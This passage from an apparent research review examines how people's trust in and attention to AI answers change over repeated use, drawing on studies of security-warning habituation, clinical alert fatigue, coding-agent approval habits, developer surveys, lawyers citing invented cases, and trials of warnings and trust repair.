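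The comparison is rough. The pharmacists also reacted much more strongly than under the rule, which gives a first fall of about five points, so their ratings may partly have reflected annoyance at the latest error. The bottom of the rating scale may also have limited later falls.

Kahr's dissertation reports that people became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with an AI system. They may have become desensitised, or they may have learned that the errors were rare or easy to correct. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to see different numbers of errors, use further successes to bring their trust to the same level, and then show everyone the same new error. If trust fell less among those who had seen more errors, the researchers would still need to check whether this was only because those people had seen more of the AI's results, so that one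 new error changed their overall judgement less.

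## Measurements of attention to repeated warnings and explanations

Most research on trust in AI can't distinguish users who have stopped reading explanations from those who read every line and approve, because both can rate their trust at 5 out of 7. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, and 24 of these measured trust only by asking people about it. One study also recorded bodily signals but still relied on participants' own reports to measure trust. The best measurements of attention come from research on computer security warnings.

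### What the measures capture

An eye tracker records fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail. People make fewer fixations on a picture they have seen before. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, and activity in visual areas typically falls when the same image returns. Ordinary software can record cruder measures, such as how long an explanation stays on the screen and whether the user opens its sources.

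Reading time is most informative when it is very short. At 240 words a minute, a 200-word explanation (the maximum length in the forty-task study by Fan and colleagues) takes 50 seconds to read. Someone who rates the answer after ten seconds has probably skipped most of the explanation. A fall in reading time from 60 to 45 seconds is harder to interpret because people also read faster with practice.

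Fewer fixations can reflect either less attention or memory of the image, since a person who remembers an image needs to look at less of it. A user can also stare at an incorrect sentence about warfarin levels without noticing the error. Researchers therefore need to test behaviour as well as eye movements, for example by planting an error that an attentive user would catch.

### Five days of security warnings

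In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 15 young adults at the same time of day on five consecutive days while tracking their gaze. Each day, participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, for three seconds each time, and rated their severity. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest alternated between four designs: one with a symbol, one with a red background and two with animations.

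The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, including 20 new ones each day. The new pictures helped separate habituation from fatigue, because a tired participant would also respond less to them.

Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as warnings repeated within a session, and participants' eye movements declined over the week. An earlier fMRI study found a steep drop in brain activity after only the second exposure, according to the abstract quoted in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015).

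| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations per viewing | 9.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Total fixation time (seconds) | 2.35 | 2.20 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 2.08 |

More than half of the fall in fixations came between the first and second days. On the last day, participants still looked at the warning for more than two of the three seconds.

Attention partly recovered overnight. Participants made an estimated 0.76 fewer fixations on the fourth viewing of a warning in a session than on the first. They made an estimated 0.37 more on the first viewing the next day than on the last viewing the day before, regaining roughly half of what they had lost. Vance and colleagues also report that the recovery shrank over the week, but the evidence for this is weak. Their test statistic for the eye-tracking data corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.10, and the brain data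 showed no clear trend.

Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in fixations by about a third within a session and by about a fifth over the week, but participants still habituated to the changing warnings.

### Three weeks on participants' own phones

To find out whether people also act on warnings less, Vance and colleagues ran a field experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. Most were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper. Four were risky: charging the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording through the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data. The students were told to reject any app that requested one of these, and had to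 pass a quiz on them before starting.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day. Those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. For students whose warnings kept changing, the rate fell from 87% to 76%. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject a risky app, though the effect was only marginally significant.

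This decline is much slower than in the earlier habituation example, where the user's chance of noticing an error fell by 5% with each answer. The students with unchanging warnings saw about 71 of them, so their rejection rate fell by about 0.6% per warning. If the user in the example started by noticing every error and habituated at this slower rate, her expected accuracy after 40 answers would be 0.41 instead of 0.68. Her accuracy would take nearly 350 answers, not 46, to climb back to 0.70. But she is unlikely to start by noticing every error, because nobody has given her a list of what to look for.

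Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed risky apps, so they may have learned that they could safely ignore the warnings. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this "crying wolf" effect, but point out that it applied to both groups, and students with changing warnings remained much more careful. The warnings' appearance therefore mattered, perhaps partly because an animated warning seems more serious. The 11-point fall among students with changing warnings could be due to habituation, this learning, or the nuisance of finding another app.

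### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

If a doctor prescribed ibuprofen to a patient taking warfarin, the prescribing software would probably show an alert about the interaction. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 medication alerts and found that clinicians had overridden 53% of them. The researchers judged about half of the overrides appropriate, with the proportion ranging from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for alerts about allergies. A high override rate therefore does not by itself show that clinicians have stopped paying attention.

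In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the possible causes of alert fatigue, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder about recommended care for each additional reminder they received in the same visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months.

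Simple habituation would predict such a decline. The results fit better with overload during busy visits and with clinicians sensibly dismissing reminders they had already considered for the same patient. They do not rule out habituation, because clinicians could have accepted as many reminders as before while reading them less carefully, and the records do not capture how carefully they read.

### Attention to AI answers and notices

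Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google Users Are Less Likely to Click on Links When an AI Summary Appears in the Results*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. These users clicked on a source link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Because the data are pooled over a single month, they cannot show whether people used to click more. Many may have skipped the links because the summary had already told them what they wanted to know.

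To show habituation, a study would have to follow the same people over time and compare how often they check sources on similar questions. Someone who first asks about her medication and later asks mostly about recipes will check fewer sources even if she is just as careful.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) suggests that people might stop fact-checking if AI becomes accurate often enough. Hall, an expert quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, expects employees who review AI output to "tune out" when they rarely find a mistake. Coney, another expert quoted in the article, says that experts may accept an output without deeper analysis if it has the expected structure, plausible conclusions and a professional tone.

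These are opinions, not measurements, but Coney's point seems especially relevant to misleading explanations, which can have all of these features. People could also check less for reasons other than habituation. If an assistant's error rate fell from one in ten to one in a hundred, a user who checked every answer would find a tenth as many errors for the same effort, and might reasonably decide to check only the answers that matter most.

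The notice in many assistants that AI can make mistakes is closer to a security warning. Its wording and position are the same every time, and users don't have to respond to it, so they will probably stop noticing it, perhaps sooner than the students stopped heeding warnings that required a decision. But they may not lose much by ignoring it, because it doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

The common practice of excluding participants who fail attention checks can also hide inattention. Freel and colleagues, for example, included six checks in their survey and excluded anyone who failed even one. This is a sensible way to get reliable trust ratings, but in a study of habituation it would remove some of the habituated participants.

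### The idea of "AI error blindness"

Abramson and colleagues use the term "AI error blindness" for the possibility that users become desensitised to an AI's mistakes after repeated exposure. The term does not seem to be established, and they suggest only that the effect "may" happen, in a passage on future research. They cite a 2019 paper by Logg, Minson and Moore, but that paper is about people preferring algorithmic to human judgement, not getting used to errors.

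"AI error blindness", the idea that repeated errors dull users' reactions, is a hypothesis. Some of the 33 studies in the review varied whether the AI was right, but the review reports no finding that repeated errors had this effect. It classes only two as studies of errors, and both were mainly about when an error occurred. In one of them, the experiment by Freel and colleagues, nobody saw more than one error.

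The name is also a little misleading, because "blindness" suggests habituation, while the definition describes desensitisation. Neither the pharmacists in Kim and colleagues' study nor the participants in Anthis and colleagues' experiment showed clear signs of desensitisation. But both groups could easily see whether the AI had succeeded, and people may respond differently to errors they have to find themselves.

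Noticing an AI's errors does not necessarily stop people from adopting them. Scientific American describes research in which participants classified images with suggestions from a fictitious AI that made one kind of mistake more than the other. Participants kept making the same kind of mistake after the suggestions stopped, although in one of the experiments 80% of them had noticed that the AI made errors. This isn't evidence of desensitisation, because their reactions to the errors may have been just as weak at the beginning.

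### Familiar form and new content

In the field experiment, students missed more and more of the risky permissions, even though the permissions changed from app to app and only the look of the warning stayed the same. In this respect the warnings resembled explanations, which also have new content each time. Vance and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), who showed people the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

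Habituation can spread between different kinds of message. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and an fMRI experiment, found that people who had habituated to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings. This may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different response. An assistant's right and wrong explanations usually have the same layout and tone, so a long run of sound ones could well make a user less attentive to a misleading one that follows.

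However, the permission lists came from a pool of only 17 short phrases, which students could soon recognise at a glance. An explanation answers a question the user has just asked, so she may read it with interest. This should slow habituation, at least for questions she cares about. Stock phrases and standard formatting in explanations are more like the warnings, and she may start to skip those while still reading the rest.

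The consequences of not reading also differ. Any student who read the permission list could see that an app wanted to delete photos. A pharmacist who reads the explanation about warfarin and ibuprofen has a similar chance to catch the mistake, but loses it if she starts to skim. The woman with the sore back probably couldn't find the fault, and reading the explanation may only strengthen her belief in the wrong answer, as deceptive explanations did in the experiment by Danry and colleagues. She might be harder to mislead if she stopped reading the explanations, unless she had also got used to accepting whatever the assistant told her.

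## Studies that follow users for weeks or months

Most experiments on AI advice last about an hour. But people use the same assistant for months, and a habit of accepting whatever it tells them would take time to form. Studies that follow users for that long can show whether the habit forms. However, the longer a study runs, the less its researchers usually know about which explanations were misleading.

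### What a longer study gains and loses

A single experimental session with fixed questions can't show how trust changes when users choose what to ask, because participants have to judge each answer whatever they think of the AI. At home, the woman on warfarin can take some of her questions elsewhere. Suppose her assistant is right about recipes 90% of the time and about drugs 60% of the time, and she asks about both equally often. Three-quarters of its answers are right. If she then takes most of her drug questions to a pharmacist, so that nine in ten of her remaining questions are about recipes, 87% of its answers are right. She is safer, and her overall trust in the assistant may well go up, even though she is no better at judging its explanations.

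A longer study also gives people time to sleep and forget. In an experiment by Vance and colleagues, attention to security warnings partly recovered overnight, and an error that alarms a user may hardly affect her a few days later. A longer study also allows time for real consequences to appear. Simulations were the most common kind of AI system in the studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, and people presumably have less at stake with a simulation than with an assistant they chose themselves.

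The main drawback of these longer studies is that researchers have less control. When people ask their own questions, researchers seldom know which answers were wrong, so they can measure average trust but not whether users trust correct answers more than wrong ones. The assistant may also change during the study because companies keep updating their models. A rise in trust over six months could be a reasonable response to a better product.

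Researchers could regain experimental control by planting misleading explanations in an assistant that people use for their own affairs, but this would be hard to justify. Danry and colleagues could reveal their deceptions at the end of a short session, but in a month-long study, participants might take medication or move their savings because of a misleading explanation before researchers told them about it.

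People also drop out of these studies, and those who stay differ from those who leave. If ibuprofen made the woman bleed, she might stop using the assistant, and no later measurement would include her disappointment.

Suppose 100 people start using an assistant. Half rate their trust at 6 out of 7, half rate it at 4, and nobody's rating ever changes. Each month, 10% of the remaining users in the first group stop using the assistant, as do 40% of those in the second. Average trust among those still using it rises from 5.0 to 5.5 after three months and to 5.8 after six. Comparing each remaining user's ratings with their own earlier ones would correctly show no change. But if the users whose trust falls furthest are the most likely to leave, even that comparison makes the trend in trust look too favourable, because it includes only people who kept using the assistant.

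### A panel of students and staff

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and academic staff at a German technical institute three times over about six months. Each questionnaire took 10 to 15 minutes, covered participants' use and opinion of AI, and included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation with constraints. The table gives the main figures, including some head counts calculated from the published percentages.

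| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Men | 11 | 23 | 9 |
| Women | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Daily AI users | 11 (52%) | 23 (64%) | 22 (96%) |
| Users of the main "hybrid" workflow | 3 (14%) | 9 (26%) | 9 (39%) |
| Perceived reliability of AI (1–8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Perceived data safety (1–8) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

The third-wave percentages come from at most 23 people, so a single answer can move them by more than four percentage points. The paper highlights a 2.7-fold increase in the share of people who think, search the internet, ask ChatGPT and then process the result further, but the number of people reporting this workflow rose only from three to nine. Nine people also reported it in the second wave, so the later rise from 26% to 39% is due entirely to the smaller number of participants.

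Hümmer and colleagues call the study a panel, but each later wave could include newcomers as well as people who returned. They attribute the changing numbers to drop-out and new entrants but don't say how many people returned. The head counts imply that at least 15 of the 36 people in the second wave were new. At least 14 of that wave's 23 men were missing from the third, so at least 39% of the second wave dropped out.

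This matters for the most relevant result, the rise in average perceived reliability from 4.1 to 5.0 between the first two waves. Suppose ten of the original participants returned and gave the same ratings as before, averaging 4.1. If the 26 newcomers averaged 5.3, the overall average would rise to 5.0 without anyone changing their mind.

The researchers ran no significance tests. Treating the first and third waves as separate groups gives the overall rise of 0.8 points a margin of error of about 0.8, so the rise may be real but could also be close to zero. Perceived data safety fell by a full point over the same period, with a larger margin of error. If both changes are real, participants came to think better of AI's answers and worse of how it handles their data, and a single question about trust could have shown no change.

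The study also compared participants' confidence with their accuracy on the mathematical problems. On the hardest one, 11 of 23 people (47.8%) answered correctly. Belief that the solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher, which puts it at about 82%. But only participants who had used ChatGPT for a problem were asked about their belief in the solution, while the accuracy figure seems to include everyone. The gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between the two groups.

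A similar doubt applies to the reported fall in accuracy from the easiest problem to the hardest (95.2%, 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8%). In waves of this size, the first two percentages are possible only with 21 people, while the last fits a group of 23. Two people in the third wave may have skipped the earlier problems, or the comparison may combine the first wave with the third.

Even a larger sample would show little about misleading explanations, because the researchers knew the correct answers but did not control what ChatGPT told users. The gap between average belief and average accuracy also measures only overall calibration. To measure whether users could tell right solutions from wrong ones, the researchers would need to compare users' confidence when ChatGPT's solution was right with their confidence when it was wrong.

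### Trust in accuracy and emotional attachment

Random assignment can solve some of these problems. A few trials have followed chatbot users for a month, but they mostly concern feelings towards the chatbot. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab assigned nearly a thousand people to different ways of using ChatGPT over four weeks. They mainly measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

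Kirk and colleagues ran four-week trials in which they varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. The appeal of the relationship-seeking chatbots declined over the month, while signs of attachment to them grew. Neither appeal nor attachment shows whether users believe a chatbot's answers, because someone may know that her AI companion invents things and still miss it when it is unavailable.

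*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a design that could help separate attachment to one chatbot from a general attitude to chatbots. The researchers recruited 139 people who already used an AI companion, had them interact with a generic chatbot over four weeks, and compared how they responded to each chatbot. They chose four weeks because earlier research suggested this was the minimum needed to detect nonlinear changes.

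Participants had to verify that they used a companion and show records of several chat sessions. This was a sensible precaution against false claims, but it excluded people who had tried a companion once and disliked it. The sample was therefore limited from the start to people who had kept using one.

To use such a trial to study trust in accuracy, researchers would need to add questions with known answers and have the chatbot get some wrong. They could then see whether people who became attached to the chatbot also became more willing to accept its mistakes.

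### What experienced users of coding agents do

Companies that run AI systems can observe users' behaviour for months without asking them anything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running code. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action. Users can turn on full auto-approval, and they can interrupt the agent at any time.

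People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the rate was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

The rise in auto-approval could be a sign of complacency, but Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving every action to watching the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. The company, which sells the product, also mentions less favorable explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and new users may approve each action only because that is the default setting. Users might also turn on auto-approval because they find the requests annoying, whatever they think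 of the agent's reliability.

The increase in auto-approval could directly cause part of the increase in interruptions. Users who approve each step can stop a bad one by refusing it, but users with auto-approval have to interrupt. For this to explain the whole increase, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns with auto-approval and only 1% without it, assuming both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Such a large difference seems unlikely, so harder tasks or differences between users probably contributed too.

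Users also interrupt for reasons other than noticing an error. Anthropic had its Claude model classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. The records don't show how many errors these users let through.

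The curves are also subject to survivorship bias. They use all sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so at high levels of experience they describe only people who kept using the product. Anthropic published the figures 152 days later, on 18 February 2026. Anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, which is rather unusual for a customer.

Auto-approval could rise from 20% of new users to 40% of those who reach 750 sessions without any change in trust. This would happen if a fifth of new users always auto-approved, the rest never did, and the first group were 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions. Impatient programmers with plenty of work for the agent might well be more likely both to auto-approve and to keep using it. Anthropic could check this by looking up how often people who eventually reached 750 sessions auto-approved in their first 50.

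The 99.9th-percentile turn length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic suggests that growing trust among heavy users contributed. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, and one of Anthropic's explanations is that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. New users could lower the figure by changing the mix of users, even if existing users behaved as before.

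Less human intervention can also be justified, because users have less to correct if the agent makes fewer mistakes. From August to December, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled (again according to Claude's classification).

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study from outside Anthropic, analyses coding-agent sessions from real users. They interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and this rate was stable over time. That could still be consistent with Anthropic's results, because if inexperienced users kept joining, the overall rate could stay level even as individuals interrupted more often.

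Interruptions were only a small part of users' resistance in *SWE-chat*. Users also pushed back against the agent's response after about 46% of prompts. They did so about as often when they left all the coding to the agent (vibe coding) as when they wrote code with it, even though vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at 3.2 times the rate of collaborative changes and 3.8 times the rate of code written by humans alone. Users may have been objecting to what the program did, which they could see by running it, whereas a vulnerability can stay hidden in code that works.

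Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. The woman on warfarin can't test her assistant's answer in a comparable way, so we may learn little about what she will do from experienced users of coding agents.

### Yearly surveys of developers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 84% of respondents in 2025 used AI tools in their development work or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Meanwhile, the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Shein (2025), in *Stack Overflow*, reports that the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%. These figures imply that the undecided share shrank from about 26% to 21%.

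Stack Overflow's own summary, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), likewise describes growing use and falling trust. Reliance seems to be rising while trust falls across a large population, perhaps because the tools still save people time after they have checked the work. The adoption figure is a loose measure of reliance because it also includes people who only planned to use AI.

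But the surveys don't follow the same respondents, so they can't show that any individual lost trust. Suppose 100 developers answered in 2024, of whom 43 trusted AI's accuracy. A fall to 33% in the next survey could mean that ten of them lost trust, or that 25 lost trust and 15 others gained it. It could also happen without anyone changing their mind, if 15 of the trusting developers didn't answer the next survey, leaving 28 who trusted AI among 85 respondents.

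The last possibility is plausible. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow recruits volunteers for its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. A developer who is happy with an assistant's answers has less reason to visit a site where people answer programming questions, and so is less likely to see the survey. The number of responses fell from 49,009 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026, but we can't tell from these totals who left or why.

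An influx of sceptical new users is a weaker explanation for the fall in 2025. Suppose the trust question covered people who used AI or planned to, and everyone who joined that group between the two years distrusted AI. If nobody else had changed their answer, the share who trusted AI would have fallen only from 43% to 39%.

The 2026 results do not clearly continue either trend. Our World in Data notes that the survey question changed from whether people used AI tools in their "development process" to whether they used tools or agents in their "role at work", with respondents ticking the kinds they used. The survey also dropped the question about whether respondents were developers by profession, so the group labelled "professional developers" is defined differently.

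Libnanews' *Developers* reports that in the 2026 results, almost half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% were willing to trust it for important decisions. Neither figure can be compared with the earlier 33% to show that trust rose or fell, because the answers describe different conditions.

Trusting AI only when its work is easy to check can protect developers, but how well depends on the check. ADTmag describes developers' complaints about AI output that looks plausible, compiles (so the computer accepts it as valid code) and still wastes their time. Someone who stops checking once the code compiles could miss such errors every time. The surveys cover AI tools in general, so they can't show whether falling trust has made developers better at spotting wrong answers.

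### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts provide a rare public record of people relying on wrong AI output. When an assistant supports a legal claim by citing a precedent that does not exist, the citation works as a misleading explanation because it makes the claim look well founded. *Mata v. Avianca*, the US case in which lawyers filed such citations, should have been a warning to the profession.

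AI errors have kept reaching the courts despite the warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that a database by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, lists more than 1,400 cases from three years in which courts addressed such errors. Charlotin says the list appeared to be growing exponentially until additions levelled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter.

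Lawyers' behaviour could still be changing even if the number of decisions has levelled off. That number depends on how many people use AI for court filings, how often they leave an error in, and how often a judge or opponent notices. If the number of users doubled and judges and opponents became no better at noticing errors, a constant number of decisions would mean that each user was leaving in half as many errors on average. Decisions also come some time after the filings they concern. And the database includes people who represent themselves, many of whom have probably never heard of the Avianca case.

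The lawyers who appear in it may also be different people each quarter. A lawyer who files an invented case for the first time may know from the news that AI makes such errors but never have been misled by one before. If new lawyers kept filing invented cases, that would show that publicity does not reach or persuade everyone, but not that people stop reacting to errors after repeated exposure.

Lawyers who repeat the offense are more informative because they have already received something close to confirmation that the earlier material was false. The Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that one of his filings cited a made-up precedent and promised not to do it again. He then cited, in one justice's words, "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". At least one other lawyer was sanctioned that week for continuing to file invented material after a warning.

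These lawyers could have found the problem by looking up the cases, which takes far less expertise than spotting the fault in the explanation about warfarin. They apparently did not, perhaps because they still trusted the assistant or had become so used to well-formatted citations that they no longer looked at them. They may also have been short of time, left the drafting to someone else, or asked the same assistant whether its cases were real. The court record of a false citation does not usually show which of these happened.

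Researchers also can't tell from the database how common such relapses are, because it doesn't identify lawyers who began checking every citation after one embarrassment. To find out, they would have to follow everyone who had received a warning and compare their later filings with those of similar lawyers who had not been warned.

### Deliberately misleading explanations over several sessions

None of these studies deliberately gave users misleading explanations and tracked their trust beyond a single session. The panel and the yearly surveys recorded opinions without controlling what the AI told people, and the usage records contain behaviour but no trust ratings. The month-long trials controlled which kind of chatbot people used but were mainly about its emotional effects.

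*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) identifies the same gap for unintentional errors, specifically hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. The paper says that most research on trust in these models uses predefined tasks or controlled settings, and that how trust develops in everyday use is still poorly understood. It describes trust as recursive, with each experience shaping how the user judges the next one. If so, a single-session study may capture only the beginning of the process.

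The three-week phone experiment by Vance and colleagues is probably the closest existing model for studying repeated exposure to misleading AI explanations, but its students knew beforehand what to reject, and the warnings they saw were accurate.

A version for AI explanations could have people ask a study assistant a few questions every weekday, on subjects where a wrong answer would do no harm. Researchers would randomly vary how often its explanations were misleading, include a group that received only correct answers, and measure trust in right and wrong answers separately each week. They would also need to ask people who dropped out why they stopped. This would restore the control that everyday studies lack, but people may not bother to scrutinise an answer that cannot hurt them, so the results might not apply to riskier questions, such as one about warfarin.

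## Trials of ways to help users recalibrate

A remedy can reduce the number of wrong answers people accept without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a warning might make users reject one more in every ten answers to yes-or-no questions, regardless of whether the answers are right. Users would then end up with 5 percentage points more correct answers if the assistant is right 25% of the time, but 8 points fewer if it is right 90% of the time. A remedy recalibrates trust in individual answers only if it lowers trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. For someone who uses an assistant every day, the effect also has to last. By this test, ground-truth feedback helped only partly, and an instruction to be sceptical hardly helped at all.

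### Warnings about the risk of error

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings on 175 students and then on 198 and 243 people recruited online. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells. An AI labelled the first 60 pictures positive or negative, and participants judged another 25 without its help. The AI mislabelled ten of the 60, and all ten had the same 60-to-40 mix of cells. It gave no reasons for its labels, so the experiments concern wrong advice but not misleading explanations.

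In the first experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. In the later experiments, participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misjudged the kind of picture that the AI got wrong. The figures for Experiment 2 are averages across two versions of the task.

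| Experiment | Information | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, warned participants followed wrong advice less often without rejecting noticeably more of the right advice. Every group made errors 5% to 7% of the time on equally close pictures where the AI was right. Students who received no information also followed wrong advice more often in the second half of the AI phase than in the first, while the "20% wrong" group stayed steady. Stressing errors may work better than stressing accuracy, but the two informed groups did not differ significantly.

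Experiment 3 used the same general warning as Experiment 2 and found no significant benefit while the AI was on. Combining the two experiments gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points (margin of error about 7), so the warning probably helps, though less than Experiment 2 alone suggests. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning also made people less likely to copy the AI's mistakes later, because once the AI was off, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had its help. However, the difference between warned and unwarned participants (15% against 24%) was not significant.

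Knowing how often the AI was wrong did not protect people from following its wrong advice. In Experiment 1, the students who received no information estimated its error rate most accurately (22%; the real rate was 17%), yet they followed its wrong advice most often.

The task also suited warnings unusually well because participants could see the cells for themselves. People without the AI misjudged only 4% of the critical pictures, so a warning only had to make participants look carefully. The woman with the sore back has nothing similar to look at. The online sessions took about 14 minutes, and people heed unchanging warnings less over several weeks, so even this benefit might fade.

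### Showing users a system's limits

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific warning on 418 adults in the UK. Participants rated an AI's assessments of 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the AI was likely to be on that image, and a map of the areas that influenced the AI.

Before starting, one group saw examples of confident and unconfident assessments and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's assessment considerably. A low-information group saw no examples, and three other groups saw examples but not the effect of these distortions.

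The group that learned about the distortions trusted the assessments more than the low-information group did, averaging 0.73 compared with 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The disclosure itself may not have caused this, because people who saw the same mix of examples without the distortions averaged about 0.71, not significantly different from 0.73. Seeing examples may have made the system feel more familiar, whether or not they revealed its faults.

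Ventura and colleagues measured calibration by comparing each person's trust with how well the AI performed across the cases that person saw. The disclosure affected this measure in some analyses, but the measure can't show whether anyone trusted the correct assessments more than the incorrect ones. The data are public, so other researchers could check this.

Participants did not learn the true diagnoses, and their trust fell by only about 0.03 over the 15 cases. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, but their models of how it changed over time did not give reliable estimates, so this does not show that calibration stayed the same.

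### Deciding first and checking evidence

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they have an independent view to compare with its advice. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To trust or to think*, as evidence that this "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance and can improve joint performance, even when the AI's advice comes with an explanation.

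Answering before seeing the AI's advice is unlikely to be enough when a user knows little about the subject. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues always answered first, and without feedback the assistants still reversed most of the answers participants were unsure about. The share might have been even higher if participants had seen the advice first, but no group did. The benefit of answering first could also fade with repetition. A user who has to enter an answer twenty times a day may soon enter anything to get to the next screen, and only a study lasting weeks could show whether this happens.

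A user who knows little about a subject might do better checking evidence than judging an argument. For the question about ibuprofen, a link to the passage on painkillers in the warfarin leaflet would be more useful than a fluent paragraph about blood levels. Adding arguments generally does not seem to help much. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

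But a source helps only if the user opens it, and people in Pew's browsing data rarely did. In the forty-task study, the style of explanation that most favoured wrong answers included cited sources or statistics, so a citation may persuade people who never check it. A good test would give people the same right and wrong answers with either an argument or the relevant passage from a source, and repeat this over several weeks. None of the trials in this section made that comparison.

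### Repairing trust after an error

Research on trust repair is usually about restoring trust after a failure, which is a different goal from making trust accurate. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) asked 294 South Koreans with investment experience to consider three rounds of hypothetical financial advice and rate their trust from 1 to 7 in each. For about two thirds of them, the second recommendation lost money. Half of that group then read an explanation, which gave causes such as a decline in biotech shares and advised them to diversify.

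| Group | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error, then explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

Trust fell sharply after the error, but by round 3 it was above its starting level in every group. The rise without an explanation was only marginally significant. Han and Ko conclude that explanations helped trust recover. However, the two groups that saw an error started almost level and ended only 0.02 points apart, so the statistical effect of the explanation must come mainly from a difference in round 2. The explanation seems to have come after the round 2 ratings, in which case it could not have caused that difference. The averages also appear to combine people with an AI adviser and people with a human one.

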